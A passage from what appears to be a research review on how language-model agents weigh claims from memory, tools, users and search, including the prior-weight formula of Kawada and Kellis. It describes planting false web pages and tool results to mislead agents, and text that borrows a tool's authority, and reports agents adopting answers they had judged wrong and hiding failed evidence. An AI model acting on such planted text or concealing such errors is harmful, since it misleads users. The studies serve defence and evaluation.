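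The two studies disagree less than they seem to. An effect of 0.43 on a seven-point scale is modest, and a similar effect would nearly fit within the half-point range that Khullar and colleagues treat as small. Chae and colleagues also asked for selections based on taste, where a model has little besides the label to tell two similar ones apart.

Other results are mixed. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 expressed 8 to 22 points more confidence in answers presented as its own than in answers presented as the user's, depending on the confidence measure. But *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek Reasoner agreed less with statements on some topics when told that it had written them.

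*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) reports a clearer null result. It offered four models corrections to drafts they had actually written earlier in the conversation, and a program had verified that each correction was an improvement. The models were no more reluctant to accept the corrections than fresh copies of the same models that hadn't written the drafts.

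A model may also fail to correct its own errors for reasons that have little to do with trust. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often correct an error in a user's message but miss the same error in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reported that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Since "Wait" contains no evidence about the answer, the models probably had the knowledge to correct themselves but seldom began a correction when continuing their own text.

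Ownership therefore seems to have some effect, mainly when a model is guessing or giving an opinion. It has much less effect when the model can see a clear correction. Ownership also doesn't fully explain how models treat earlier answers. Pagadala and colleagues found no difference between speakers on average when the wording was the same, but large differences between hedged and confident wording.

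### What happens to claims in memory

When an agent stores a claim, the record can lose any sign that the claim was the agent's own or that the agent doubted it. In Bronder's earlier trials, Claude ignored an assistant statement on its own but often accepted a code from a tool record, so a guess might also gain influence when an agent saves it and later looks it up.

*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored facts. The test conversations contained planted remarks about a user named Alice, such as a hedged mention that she had been promoted. Both products rewrote every such remark as a flat statement that she was an administrator. A store that saved the original words did not introduce this change.

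Kwon then gave five models different versions of the claim and asked them to decide on access requests from Alice, who was really only a viewer. When the memory read "Alice's clearance is admin", all five granted every request that an administrator could make. With "Alice is probably an admin", the two Claude models granted none of these requests and the other three granted roughly 30% to 50%. Adding "a user states" to the unhedged version made a clear difference for only one model. Labeling it as coming from a "system of record" made no difference, but it couldn't have increased approvals because the models already granted all of these requests without the label.

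These remarks came from users, but agents' own suggestions can change in the same way. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the memories of two agent systems after conversations containing proposals that the user never acknowledged. Of the proposals that reached memory, 86% to 100% were recorded as confirmed information or facts about the user.

An agent can also draw a wrong lesson from its own experience. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), agents built towers of blocks and kept notes on what they learned. One of the weakest builders wrote in its notes that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers deleted this belief, its towers became significantly taller. In an example from *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026), an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid.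 The agent blames the order of its steps and saves advice to reorder them and try again, so its notes still recommend the forbidden payment.

Repetition can make such errors harder to remove. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues had five models answer the same question 150 times from a store of notes. The question was about an invented company, so the models had no prior knowledge of it. The store began with ten notes, nine of which gave a figure with one wrong digit. Each time, the model read eight notes picked at random, answered, and added its answer to the store.

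The stores rarely ended up evenly mixed. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false notes and 39 with mostly true ones. Each new note rested only on earlier notes, so later copies added no evidence, but they made the answer they repeated more likely to come up again. An agent that reads eight copies may seem to have eight sources when it has one. Even in the 39 runs that ended mostly true, most of the notes were false at the start, so models don't simply follow the majority.

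Knowing the subject partly protected models from copying false answers. When a false answer about a real fact appeared in all eight notes, models copied it 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. All of these figures depend on picking notes at random. When the researchers instead ranked notes by similarity to the question, the share of runs that ended mostly false changed by as much as 50 percentage points.

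Chen and colleagues also tried to protect the stores from false notes. Accepting only new notes that agreed with the majority made the problem worse, because once most notes were false, the filter rejected corrections. Marking where each note came from had no effect unless the mark correlated with whether the note was true. Checking a fixed number of answers against the truth helped more when the checks came early, before false notes had multiplied.

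A separate source can also stop an agent from repeatedly relying on its own stored notes. When Kwon let three models look up Alice's clearance in a reliable directory, all three made the right decision every time. Without the directory, telling models to distrust the memory only made them refer every request to someone else, including requests they should have granted.

Another remedy is to save the reasons along with the conclusion. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) had agents record what each stored verdict depended on, so that they could recheck it when those reasons no longer held. This was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and needed 37% fewer checks in the main test, but it worked only to the extent that the agent had recorded its reasons. A note that the bridge opened "probably in 1932, from memory, not looked up" would let the agent recognize in a later session that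 the note and its own recollection are the same piece of evidence.

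## How new evidence is combined with the answer a model already favours

A model usually favors some answer already when it meets a claim from a user, a search or its own notes. Whether it adopts the claim depends on how strongly it favored each answer beforehand and how much the claim sways it. The adoption rate alone therefore can't show whether a model trusted the source a great deal or only weakly favored its own answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Sebastien Kawada and Manolis Kellis, 2026) proposes a formula that separates the two factors and tests it on 12 open-weight models in more than ten million trials.

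### The formula

Kawada and Kellis's main test used arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127. A model that has to answer without any working gives some probability to 127, some to a likely slip such as 137, and very little to most other numbers. They read these probabilities directly from the model before giving it any outside information. They then added a message that proposed an answer, such as "my calculator showed 137", and read the probabilities again.

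If v is the proposed answer and y is the right one, the formula is

log[p(v) ÷ p(y)] = w × log[q(v) ÷ q(y)] + t

where q stands for the probabilities before the message and p for those after it. The final log-odds equal the initial log-odds times the prior weight w, plus a push t towards the proposed answer, which they call the evidence tilt.

A Bayesian reasoner has a prior weight of 1, so its initial odds carry over in full. With a prior weight of 0, a model's initial preferences would make no difference. The Bayesian reasoner's tilt depends only on the source. It is larger for a source that is usually right, and smaller for an answer that the source often gives by mistake. In the earlier example with sources that were right 90% and 60% of the time, only the tilt differed.

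As an invented example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.1. The odds of the wrong answer against the right one are 1 to 7, and their natural logarithm is −1.95. A tool then proposes the wrong answer with a tilt of 1.0.

| Prior weight | Log-odds after the message | Odds of the wrong answer against the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.95 + 1.0 = −0.95 | 0.39 |
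| 0.6 | −1.17 + 1.0 = −0.17 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | −0.58 + 1.0 = 0.42 | 1.5 |

The message has the same strength in every row, but only the model in the last row adopts the wrong answer, because it keeps so little of its initial preference. A low prior weight makes a model easier to mislead, and also easier to correct when it starts out wrong and the tool proposes the right answer.

### How much of the first answer survives

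To estimate the prior weight, the researchers showed each model several wrong answers to the same problem, such as 128, 137, 138 and 217, one at a time. The model had given some of these much better odds than others beforehand. If one number started with ten times the odds of another and still has ten times the odds after the model has seen each proposed, the prior weight is 1. If the advantage shrinks to about threefold, the weight is 0.5.

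The nine models that took the arithmetic test had prior weights ranging from 0.20 to 0.65, so a tenfold advantage shrank to between 1.6-fold and 4.5-fold. On word problems, logic puzzles and physics problems, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. The same model's weight can differ widely between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had a weight of 0.64 on arithmetic but only 0.17 on the logic puzzles.

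The tilts ranged from 7 to 36 on the same logarithmic scale, far larger than in the invented example. But the initial gaps were also large, because the models typically assigned an unlikely wrong number a probability of less than one in several thousand.

A weight below 1 means that a model gives its initial probabilities less weight than a Bayesian would, but this isn't necessarily bad reasoning. If those probabilities are overconfident, discounting them can bring the model closer to the truth. The models showed signs of overconfidence. On problems where a model had a typical wrong answer, it usually gave that answer a higher probability than the right one, often by a very large factor. A model that gave such odds full weight would be hard to correct.

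### What a tool result changes

Kawada and Kellis gave the models the same numbers in two ways. In one, the user's message included a sentence such as "(For reference, my calculator showed 137.)" or "I believe the answer is 137." In the other, the record contained a calculator call and a tool message with the number.

All nine models tested on arithmetic adopted a wrong number more often when it was credited to a tool than when it was credited to the user. The odds of adoption were between 3.4 times as high (Qwen3 4B) and more than 100 times as high (Llama 3.1 70B). Part of the increase came from a larger tilt, and the rest came from a drop in prior weight, which occurred in every model.

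| Model | Prior weight, tool result | Prior weight, user's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The average was 0.23 for tool results and 0.53 for users' sentences. In the invented example, a drop from 0.6 to 0.3 made the wrong answer win with no change in the tilt. In the most extreme case, Gemma 4 E4B, the model's initial odds had no bearing on its final odds when a number came from a tool.

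Calculators are more reliable than people at arithmetic, so a larger tilt for tool results is reasonable. The lower prior weight is harder to justify, because a Bayesian reasoner accounts for a source's reliability entirely in the tilt. Some extra discount would be justified if the source tended to make the same mistakes as the model, since its agreement with the model would then be weaker evidence. But a person doing arithmetic is more likely to share the model's mistakes than a calculator is.

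The models responded strongly to the user's wording but little to the name of the tool (calc, python or math_eval). "My calculator showed" persuaded them more than "I believe the answer is", by a median of 17.6 percentage points. In eight of the nine models, adding "I'm not fully sure I typed it in right" to the calculator report gave a result between the two. A user, or anyone else who can write text into the record, can therefore gain some of a tool's authority by describing a computation, even one that never took place.

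The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tool-result format. With the tool route, the instructions also described a calculator and how to call it, and the logic and science requests included an instruction to use the tool. Yang and colleagues' arithmetic comparison had a similar problem. Some of the effect may come from models following the task as they understood it.

It also doesn't hold for every model. Kawada and Kellis write that crediting a tool had the same positive effect on word problems, but their estimates for individual models are mixed. Adoption rose in seven of the 12 models, fell in three (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B) and showed no clear difference in the other two. The tool's name may have affected the result for Llama 3.1 8B. When the tool was called python, the model often replied with a complete program, and wrote the same one whether the tool had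 returned 18, 9 or 20. Crediting a tool lowered the prior weight on word problems in nine of the 12 models, which makes the lower weight a more consistent finding than the higher adoption.

### Why familiar mistakes persuade

The formula predicts that a wrong answer will be more persuasive if the model already found it likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, its usual mistake 0.5, and some other number 0.01. If the prior weight is 0.3 and the tilt is 1.0, the usual mistake becomes about 3.6 times as likely as the right answer when a tool proposes it. If the tool proposes the unlikely number instead, with the same tilt, that number becomes about 1.1 times as likely as the right answer.

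To test this, Kawada and Kellis had each model answer every problem 48 times without help. They used half of these answers to find the model's most common mistake on each problem, and compared it with other wrong numbers that were about as far off but had not appeared among the 48. All nine models adopted their own most common mistakes more often than the comparison numbers. Gemma 4 31B, which resisted wrong numbers better than the other models on average, adopted 65% of its most common mistakes but only 6% of the comparison numbers. The two 70B Llama models adopted 99% of their most common mistakes and about 63% to 66% of the comparison numbers.

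A model would often have made its typical mistake without any message, so some of this is not persuasion. The comparison numbers provide clearer evidence because the models had never given them as answers. The models were also more likely to adopt a comparison number if they had assigned it a higher probability beforehand.

A Bayesian reasoner would also be easier to convince of something it already half believed, and would give its initial odds more weight than these models did. The danger comes from sources that share the model's mistakes. If a source is wrong on 10% of problems and its wrong answer is always Gemma 4 31B's typical mistake, Gemma will adopt a wrong answer on about 6.5% of problems. If the source's errors resemble the comparison numbers instead, the figure is about 0.7%. The higher rate may apply to an agent that consults a copy of itself or a page written by a similar model.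 Experiments that plant arbitrary wrong values can miss this risk.

The effect of a wrong answer also depends on how well the model would have done alone. Showing models a number that was off by one raised the share of right answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems they almost never solved alone. It lowered the share from 76% to 22% on problems they usually solved, and from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved. A near miss can help because it also makes the model more likely to give neighboring numbers, including the right one.

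This makes it hard to set one level of trust for a source. Kawada and Kellis considered a source that is right 80% of the time and otherwise off by one. Always consulting it would make a model up to 9.5 percentage points less accurate than consulting it only on problems where it helps, while never consulting it would make the model 18 to 35 points less accurate. Always consulting the source was therefore better than never consulting it for all nine models, although for most of them neither rule was the best available.

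### Two messages in a row

An agent often reads several claims before it answers. In the formula, the log-odds after the first message become the prior for the second, and the prior weight applies again. With a weight of 0.3, only 9% of the initial log-odds remains after two messages.

The order of the messages then matters. Suppose the model from the first invented example, with a prior weight of 0.3, receives one message for the wrong answer and one for the right answer, each with a tilt of 1.0. It ends up favouring the right answer by about 2.4 to 1 if that message comes last, but the wrong answer by about 1.7 to 1 if the order is reversed. For a Bayesian reasoner, the two messages would cancel out in either order, and the right answer would keep its original odds of 7 to 1.

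On arithmetic, later messages counted for more in all nine models, but usually by less than the formula predicts. The effect was almost as large as predicted in Llama 3.3 70B, but less than a tenth of the predicted size in Qwen3 32B. The greater weight of later messages might explain part of the advantage that Li, Chu and colleagues found for claims placed last.

When two different messages proposed the same number, the second added less than the first, as the formula predicts. Repeating an identical tool message up to eight times changed little. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating a table could overturn a model's preference for a better source. The results may differ because their models were choosing between two conflicting tables, whereas here a single message had already multiplied the odds of the proposed number by more than a million.

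### Checking an answer and using the check

A model might adopt fewer wrong answers if it checked them. Kawada and Kellis studied this with logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Solving a puzzle means setting each of 8 to 14 variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. For example, one clause requires that x2 is false, x4 is false or x8 is true, so a proposed solution in which x2 and x4 are true and x8 is false must be wrong.

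Twelve models judged 2,287 wrong puzzle solutions in conversations where they could write out their working. Eleven rejected at least 90% of the solutions, including Qwen3 32B, which rejected all of them, and Llama 3.1 8B rejected 73%. In other conversations, the models were supposed to solve the puzzles themselves, and a user or a tool proposed the same wrong solutions. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected as judges, and Qwen3 32B adopted all of them.

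These results make the models look more inconsistent than they were. When the models had to solve the puzzle, they were told to give only the final answer, with no explanation or working. When they had to judge a solution in one word, ten of the 12 did about as well as chance at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Most of the models could therefore check a solution when they could write out their working but not in a single step, and the main test didn't allow working. The checking test that did allow it contained only wrong solutions, so a model that rejected everything would have scored perfectly. But in a separate test of single clauses, 11 models did clearly better than chance.

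Some of the science tasks give stronger evidence because the checking test included right answers as well as wrong ones. One task was about how much heat each of several objects absorbs when they reach the same temperature. The table shows five models that were good at checking these answers when they could show their working.

| Model | Accepted right answers | Rejected wrong answers | Adopted wrong answers it had rejected |
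|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 91% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93% | 99% | 96% |
| Ministral 8B | 93% | 99% | 81% |
| Ministral 14B | 93% | 99% | 70% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The researchers' highest figure for the physics and biology tasks is 99.4%, for Llama 3.1 70B on finding genes in DNA, but it is less informative. The model accepted half of the right answers in that task and rejected only 40% of the wrong ones, so its rejections were no better than guesses and there was little reason for it to act on them.

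Across these tasks, models usually went on to adopt wrong answers they had rejected in the checking test about as often as wrong answers in general. The main exception was a DNA task in which a model can check an answer letter by letter. There, several models were a few percentage points less likely to adopt an answer they had rejected.

Letting models write out their working was often not enough, because most of them wrote very little. In one version of the science tasks, they could write up to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering, but ten of the 12 typically wrote 33 or fewer. Gemma 4 31B wrote much more. On electrical circuits, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to reply at once. When it could write out its working first, it adopted 45% in the third of runs where it wrote the least and 21% in the third where it wrote the most.

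Much of the gap therefore comes from models not checking at all, which longer reasoning could fix. But Gemma still adopted 196 wrong answers in the runs where it wrote out its working, and in 54 of these it had already written down every correct value. Similarly, some agents in Yang and colleagues' study voiced doubt about a corrupted result and then reported it anyway.

The gap was also much smaller in some tasks. When the models had to assign genes to the members of a family tree, Gemma 4 31B judged every proposed answer correctly and adopted only 18% of the wrong ones. It usually replaced them with a valid answer of its own.

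### Following an outside answer through the network

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every word or symbol. Researchers can copy these numbers from one run into another and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the answer depended on something in those numbers.

Kawada and Kellis copied internal states between two runs of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on 108 arithmetic problems. In one run the prompt contained the model's typical mistake, and in the other it contained a different wrong number. Up to layer 17, copying the state at the position of the shown number made the model respond almost exactly as if the prompt had contained the other number. In later layers, this effect shrank, while the effect of copying the state at the position where the answer begins grew. The second effect overtook the first about 79%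 of the way through the network. In Qwen3 8B, this happened at 81%.

The outside number therefore stays at its own position for most of the network and reaches the answer position late. The transfer is gradual, and no single layer determines the outcome. Copying the state at the answer position at any single layer made the right answer overtake the wrong one in only 19% of problems.

They also blocked the model's attention to the shown number in layers 20 to 28. This cut the probability of the wrong answer to about a quarter, which removed roughly three fifths of the number's effect on a logarithmic scale. Blocking attention to other parts of the question did almost nothing. Similar blocks removed 39% to 71% of the effect in the five models where it was large enough to measure, though only three of those estimates were clearly above zero.

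The tracing is consistent with new evidence adding to an existing preference. With no outside number in the prompt, Llama already ranked its typical mistake first on 48% of problems and the right answer first on 13%. When the prompt contained the mistake, Llama ranked it first on 98%, mainly because the mistake rose in the ranking while the right answer hardly moved. Llama gave the number in the prompt much less often (33% of the time instead of 86%) when it was described as belonging to an unrelated problem, so it wasn't just copying any number it was shown.

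Models also differ in whether the result of a check affects their answer. One quick check in arithmetic is to look at the last digit. For example, the answer to 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, so 137 passes and 138 fails. The researchers could tell from a model's internal state whether a number had the right last digit, with 84% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and 75% in Gemma 4 E4B. They then pushed each model's state from "wrong last digit" towards "right last digit". Gemma's adoption rate rose from 37% to 53%, while Llama's barely changed. Llama's answer didn't depend on the information, even though its internal state encoded it at least as clearly as Gemma's.

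Asking an agent whether it trusts a claim may not reveal how it will use the claim. Llama adopted the number it was shown in 28 of 60 problems. When Kawada and Kellis replaced its internal state with one from a run in which it had not adopted the number, adoption fell to zero. Replacing only the part of the state most closely tied to words the model might output changed nothing, while replacing the rest had the full effect. Before answering, Llama called the shown number correct in 58 of the 60 problems, with or without the replacement. After the replacement had changed its answers, it called the number correct in none, so its stated judgment had followed its answer.

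That clean split depends on how the researchers divided the internal state. When they divided it another way, both parts affected the answer. The most detailed tracing also covers only small models. It shows how an outside number reaches the answer, whereas the pruning experiment by Shapira and colleagues was about which weights make a model accept such a number.

Most of the tracing used numbers that came from the user, so it provides little evidence about whether the route by which a number reaches the model matters. In a small comparison, moving the number into a tool message raised adoption from 94% to 98% and slightly widened the number's lead over the right answer. This agrees with the main experiment but doesn't show where in the network the difference arises.

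### How far the formula reaches

The models in these experiments have between about 3 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers turned off their ability to reason at length. The problems all have exact answers that a program can verify. Researchers can measure the prior weight only when they can read the probability of each answer, which many commercial services don't allow. Even on arithmetic the formula is an approximation, because a push towards one number also affects the probabilities of others.

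Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, told nine open-weight models about 64 tosses of a coin, then showed them 16 new ones. They measured how much weight each model gave its earlier belief, counted in new tosses. A Bayesian reasoner would give it a weight of 64. The models gave it 20 to 53 when the old tosses appeared as a list. When only the totals appeared, they gave it 9 to 151, so some models gave it too much weight. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, was no closer to 64 than the smallest. Reasoning may change the results.

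When the totals were first written out in a reasoning step, the belief was worth 58 to 67 tosses in either form. A model that writes down why it favors an answer may therefore weigh that answer more appropriately than one that must reply at once. But the models also followed the written totals when those totals were wrong, so this helps only if the reasoning states the evidence correctly.

Frontier models may also combine evidence differently. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured how far 16 pieces of evidence moved models' confidence in scientific hypotheses. The evidence multiplied the odds of the true answer by about 2.7 for a Qwen3 model without reasoning, but only about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, which moved the least. This fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that Opus 5 rejects most of what credible sources tell it. But the figures don't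 show whether the small total shift comes from a high prior weight or a small tilt.

Nobody has tested the formula on open-ended search. It assumes a set of possible answers with known starting probabilities and a message that proposes one of them. A searching agent reads pages that contain arguments as well as answers, and each page can change both its preferences and its next query. If the formula also holds for open-ended search, it supports the earlier suspicion that found claims persuade agents partly because agents search for what they already half believe.

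Researchers could test this in the replay experiment described earlier by measuring the probabilities an open-weight agent assigns to a few candidate answers before and after it sees the evidence. If the agent gave the evidence more weight in the original search than when the same text appeared in a user's message, it would be trusting what it found more. If the only difference were that it gave less weight to its earlier answer after searching, it could accept a false result without treating that result as more credible.

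## How much trust a found claim deserves

To judge whether agents trust found claims too much, we can use the odds formula to work out how much trust those claims deserve. Suppose again that the odds that the Alder Street bridge opened in 1932 start at 1 to 4, and that a web page giving this date multiplies those odds by 9 because such pages are right 90% of the time. The table shows how this update changes when the agent knows more about where its evidence came from.

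| What the agent has found | Factor | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| One page | 9 | 0.69 |
| Three pages that copied the same report | 9 | 0.69 |
| Three pages with an even chance of being copies | 16 | 0.80 |
| Three independent pages | 729 | 0.99 |
| One page out of 20, picked because it says 1932 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| One page, with a 1 in 5 chance that someone placed it to spread the claim | 3.3 | 0.45 |

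Pages that copy a report repeat the date it gives, whether that date is right or wrong. After reading one, the agent could have predicted the date in the other two, so they add no evidence about the bridge, and all three should count as one source.

An agent usually can't be sure whether pages are copies, and even moderate doubt removes most of the benefit of having three. With an even chance of copying, all three would give 1932 about 81% of the time if it were the right year (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.9³) and about 5% of the time if it weren't (half of 0.1 plus half of 0.1³). Nearly all of that 5% comes from copying, because three independent pages would almost never make the same mistake.

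How the search engine picked a page can matter even more. Suppose 20 independent pages mention the bridge, and the agent searches for "1932" and sees only a page containing that year. Even if 1932 is wrong, there is an 88% chance that at least one page makes that mistake, so finding one is hardly evidence. If the agent had searched for the opening date and got one page at random, the same page would have been worth the full factor of 9. Selection can mislead even when every page is true, as with the posts that Hu and colleagues arranged to suggest a rumor.

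Someone may also have put the page where the agent would find it. A person who wants readers to believe the year was 1932 will give that year whether or not it is correct. If there is a one-in-five chance that such a person planted the page, the probability that 1932 is correct falls from 0.69 to 0.45.

None of these calculations depends directly on whether the agent found the claim itself. A claim the agent finds deserves more trust than one on a page the user provides only if the agent's search makes biased selection or planted information less likely. Searching for an answer the agent already suspects can make biased selection more likely.

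Marchal and colleagues argue that tests of agents should cover this kind of checking. Most current tests check only whether an answer matches the retrieved text and cites it correctly. Marchal and colleagues also want agents to check the whole "epistemic supply chain" behind a claim, including the other agents that passed it on, and to disclose how much weight they gave to conflicting evidence. They also propose signed records of who made each piece of content. These records could show that three pages share an origin, but could also help governments or companies track authors.

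### One false article among thousands

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested whether agents use corroboration when it is easy to find. They generated four invented worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and had six OpenAI models answer 587 questions by searching the articles. Each model tried each question ten times with ordinary results and ten times with one false article at the top of the first search results. Several articles supported the true answer, while the false claim usually appeared in only one. The prompt included a warning that some sources were unreliable and advice to cross-reference, and the models could use up to 100 rounds of tool calls.

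| Model | Accuracy with ordinary results | Accuracy with the false article first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |

The other two models, o4-mini and o1-mini, got almost nothing right in either condition.

One question was about the maximum penalty under an invented law. Four articles gave $2.5 million, and between them they cited the law, official guidance and a court case. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a review that didn't exist, and described the $2.5 million figure as a common mistake. If each page is right 90% of the time and one of the two figures must be correct, four independent pages against one favor $2.5 million by 729 to 1. If all four had copied one report, the two figures would be equally likely on the count alone, and the false article's conspiratorial style should count against it.

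In one run, GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure. The agents hardly searched more when the evidence conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The agents' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply, so a user could not have relied on that confidence to spot the wrong answers.

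People using the same search tool correctly answered 98% of a sample of 50 questions with ordinary results and 93% with the false article, so the questions were answerable. The 93% may be somewhat too high, though, because people apparently saw each question in both conditions and some may have remembered the right answer from the ordinary version.

Shah and Ozgur never put the false article lower in the results, so their test doesn't show how much of the damage came from its rank and how much from its content. An article written to explain away competing articles in advance may be unusually persuasive. The newest of these models, GPT-5, dates from 2025, but Xiao and Yu found that result order also had large effects on several 2026 models.

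### Recovering without a warning

Agents do much better when only one result is wrong and later ones are accurate. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* started from runs in which agents had correctly answered questions from HotpotQA, a dataset that requires combining facts from Wikipedia. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. They did this 3,175 times, with three models and six kinds of alteration.

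The agents still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the runs that the researchers judged. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%. These rates are compatible with the high adoption rates in Yang and colleagues' search test, where every page of results contained the planted answer, so searching again could not help. The HotpotQA agents, by contrast, could find the truth with their next call and had already shown that they could solve the question.

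In 54.8% of the judged runs, the agent ended with the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. These runs make up more than three fifths of the recoveries. The agents often noticed when evidence was missing or plainly irrelevant, but usually didn't notice when it was fluent and wrong. Some of these runs may not have involved a correction, since a model that had already learned the Wikipedia fact could have ignored the altered result. Either way, the user doesn't learn that a tool has failed, and may rely on it for the next question.

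An agent can also have independent evidence to check a claim against. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that call tools while answering questions about images. When the model's answer was right before the call and the tool output was wrong, the answer became wrong in 43 of 309 cases, or 13.9%. That is far below the override rates for web search, perhaps because the model could still look at the image.

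### Recognizing a bad source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, tested media literacy with documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. The documents imitated sources ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and anonymous rants, and each had a web address or other source label. In one pair, the encyclopedia entry put an agency's budget at $11 billion, while a character in a story recalled it as $9.5 billion.

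The test had three tasks. In the first, only a bad source had an answer, and the model was supposed to reply "I don't know". In the second, a good source and a bad one gave different answers. In the third, the model wrote a summary from a good source and a bad one, and was supposed to leave out anything found only in the bad one. Every prompt included an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table gives the range of failure rates across the sources tested.

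| Model | Used a bad source when it had no other | Failed to give the good source's answer | Let the bad source into a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% to 100% | 10% to 34% | 20% to 79% |
| o4-mini | 96% to 100% | 1% to 7% | 24% to 79% |
| o3 | 99% to 100% | 1% to 28% | 41% to 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37% to 71% | 3% to 29% | 5% to 67% |

In the first two tasks, o3 nearly always chose the better source when it had two, but almost always repeated a figure from fan fiction when it had no other source. It could rank sources but seemed to have no minimum standard for using one. This matters when an agent searches for something obscure and finds only one page.

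The summaries show a similar gap. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then included in its summary a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the story. The highest rates in the last column all involve Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman classify as only potentially untrustworthy, so some of those inclusions are defensible.

These models are from 2024 and 2025. With real news articles, where the two sources had more similar styles, GPT-4o failed on 29% of the contradictions and Gemini on 24%. Gemini sometimes described Reuters as the more trustworthy source but still did not choose Reuters's answer.

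### Evidence that cannot settle the question

A found claim can be accurate and come from a good source without answering the question. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 frontier models whether a stock would close higher in ten trading days, which is close to a coin flip. Each model could give the client its best forecast as a probability, search for more information, or say that nobody can reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counted any forecast as a commitment.

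Models committed in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators. The probabilities they gave hardly moved, from an average of 4.7 percentage points away from 50% without the panel to 7.7 with it. The same models were almost perfect at answering questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value.

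Many of these answers were only weak commitments. A model that replied "52%" counted as having committed, although it gave the client almost the same information as a model that declined. Counting only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% cuts the commitment rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 7.5%. The forecasts were still slightly worse than always answering 50%. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.281, compared with 0.250 for always answering 50%.

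In a set of 24 cases, Aggarwal then replaced figures in the panel with ones from other dates. Commitment was 24.5% with a short panel and 37.6% with the full, accurate one. It was 38.3% when six indicators were false and 36.8% when every number was. No reader could have detected the substitution, so accepting the figures was not careless. The accuracy of the figures therefore contributed nothing to their effect here, and relevant-looking numbers were enough to prompt a forecast.

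The averages combine models that behaved very differently. Three Claude models accounted for most of the increase. Their commitment rate rose from 1.4% on the short panel to 40.3% on both the accurate panel and the wholly false one. Three other models, two of them from OpenAI, gave a forecast nearly every time, whatever they saw. Four never did, though one of those mostly produced answers that the scoring program couldn't read.

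### What the remedies cost

A remedy that makes agents reject false results may also make them reject correct ones. Yang and colleagues measured both effects for three instructions, averaged over six models. They told the agent to compare tool results with its own knowledge, to verify conflicting results with more tool calls, or to report conflicts to the user. In the table, "right" is accuracy when the tool returned correct information, and "misled" is how often agents adopted a plausible falsehood that the tool returned.

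| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, right | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, misled | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, right | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, misled | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Executor, right | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Executor, misled | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

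In search, agents told to compare give 3.3 fewer right answers per 100 correct results and adopt 7.8 fewer false claims per 100 false results. Even if every avoided false claim became a right answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of results were false. Few search tools return that many false results, so an agent on the ordinary web would probably lose accuracy by following the instruction.

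The instruction to verify did not reduce accuracy on average, though it may require more tool calls. It may also work better in practice, where a second search can return accurate results, as the later tool calls did in *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*.

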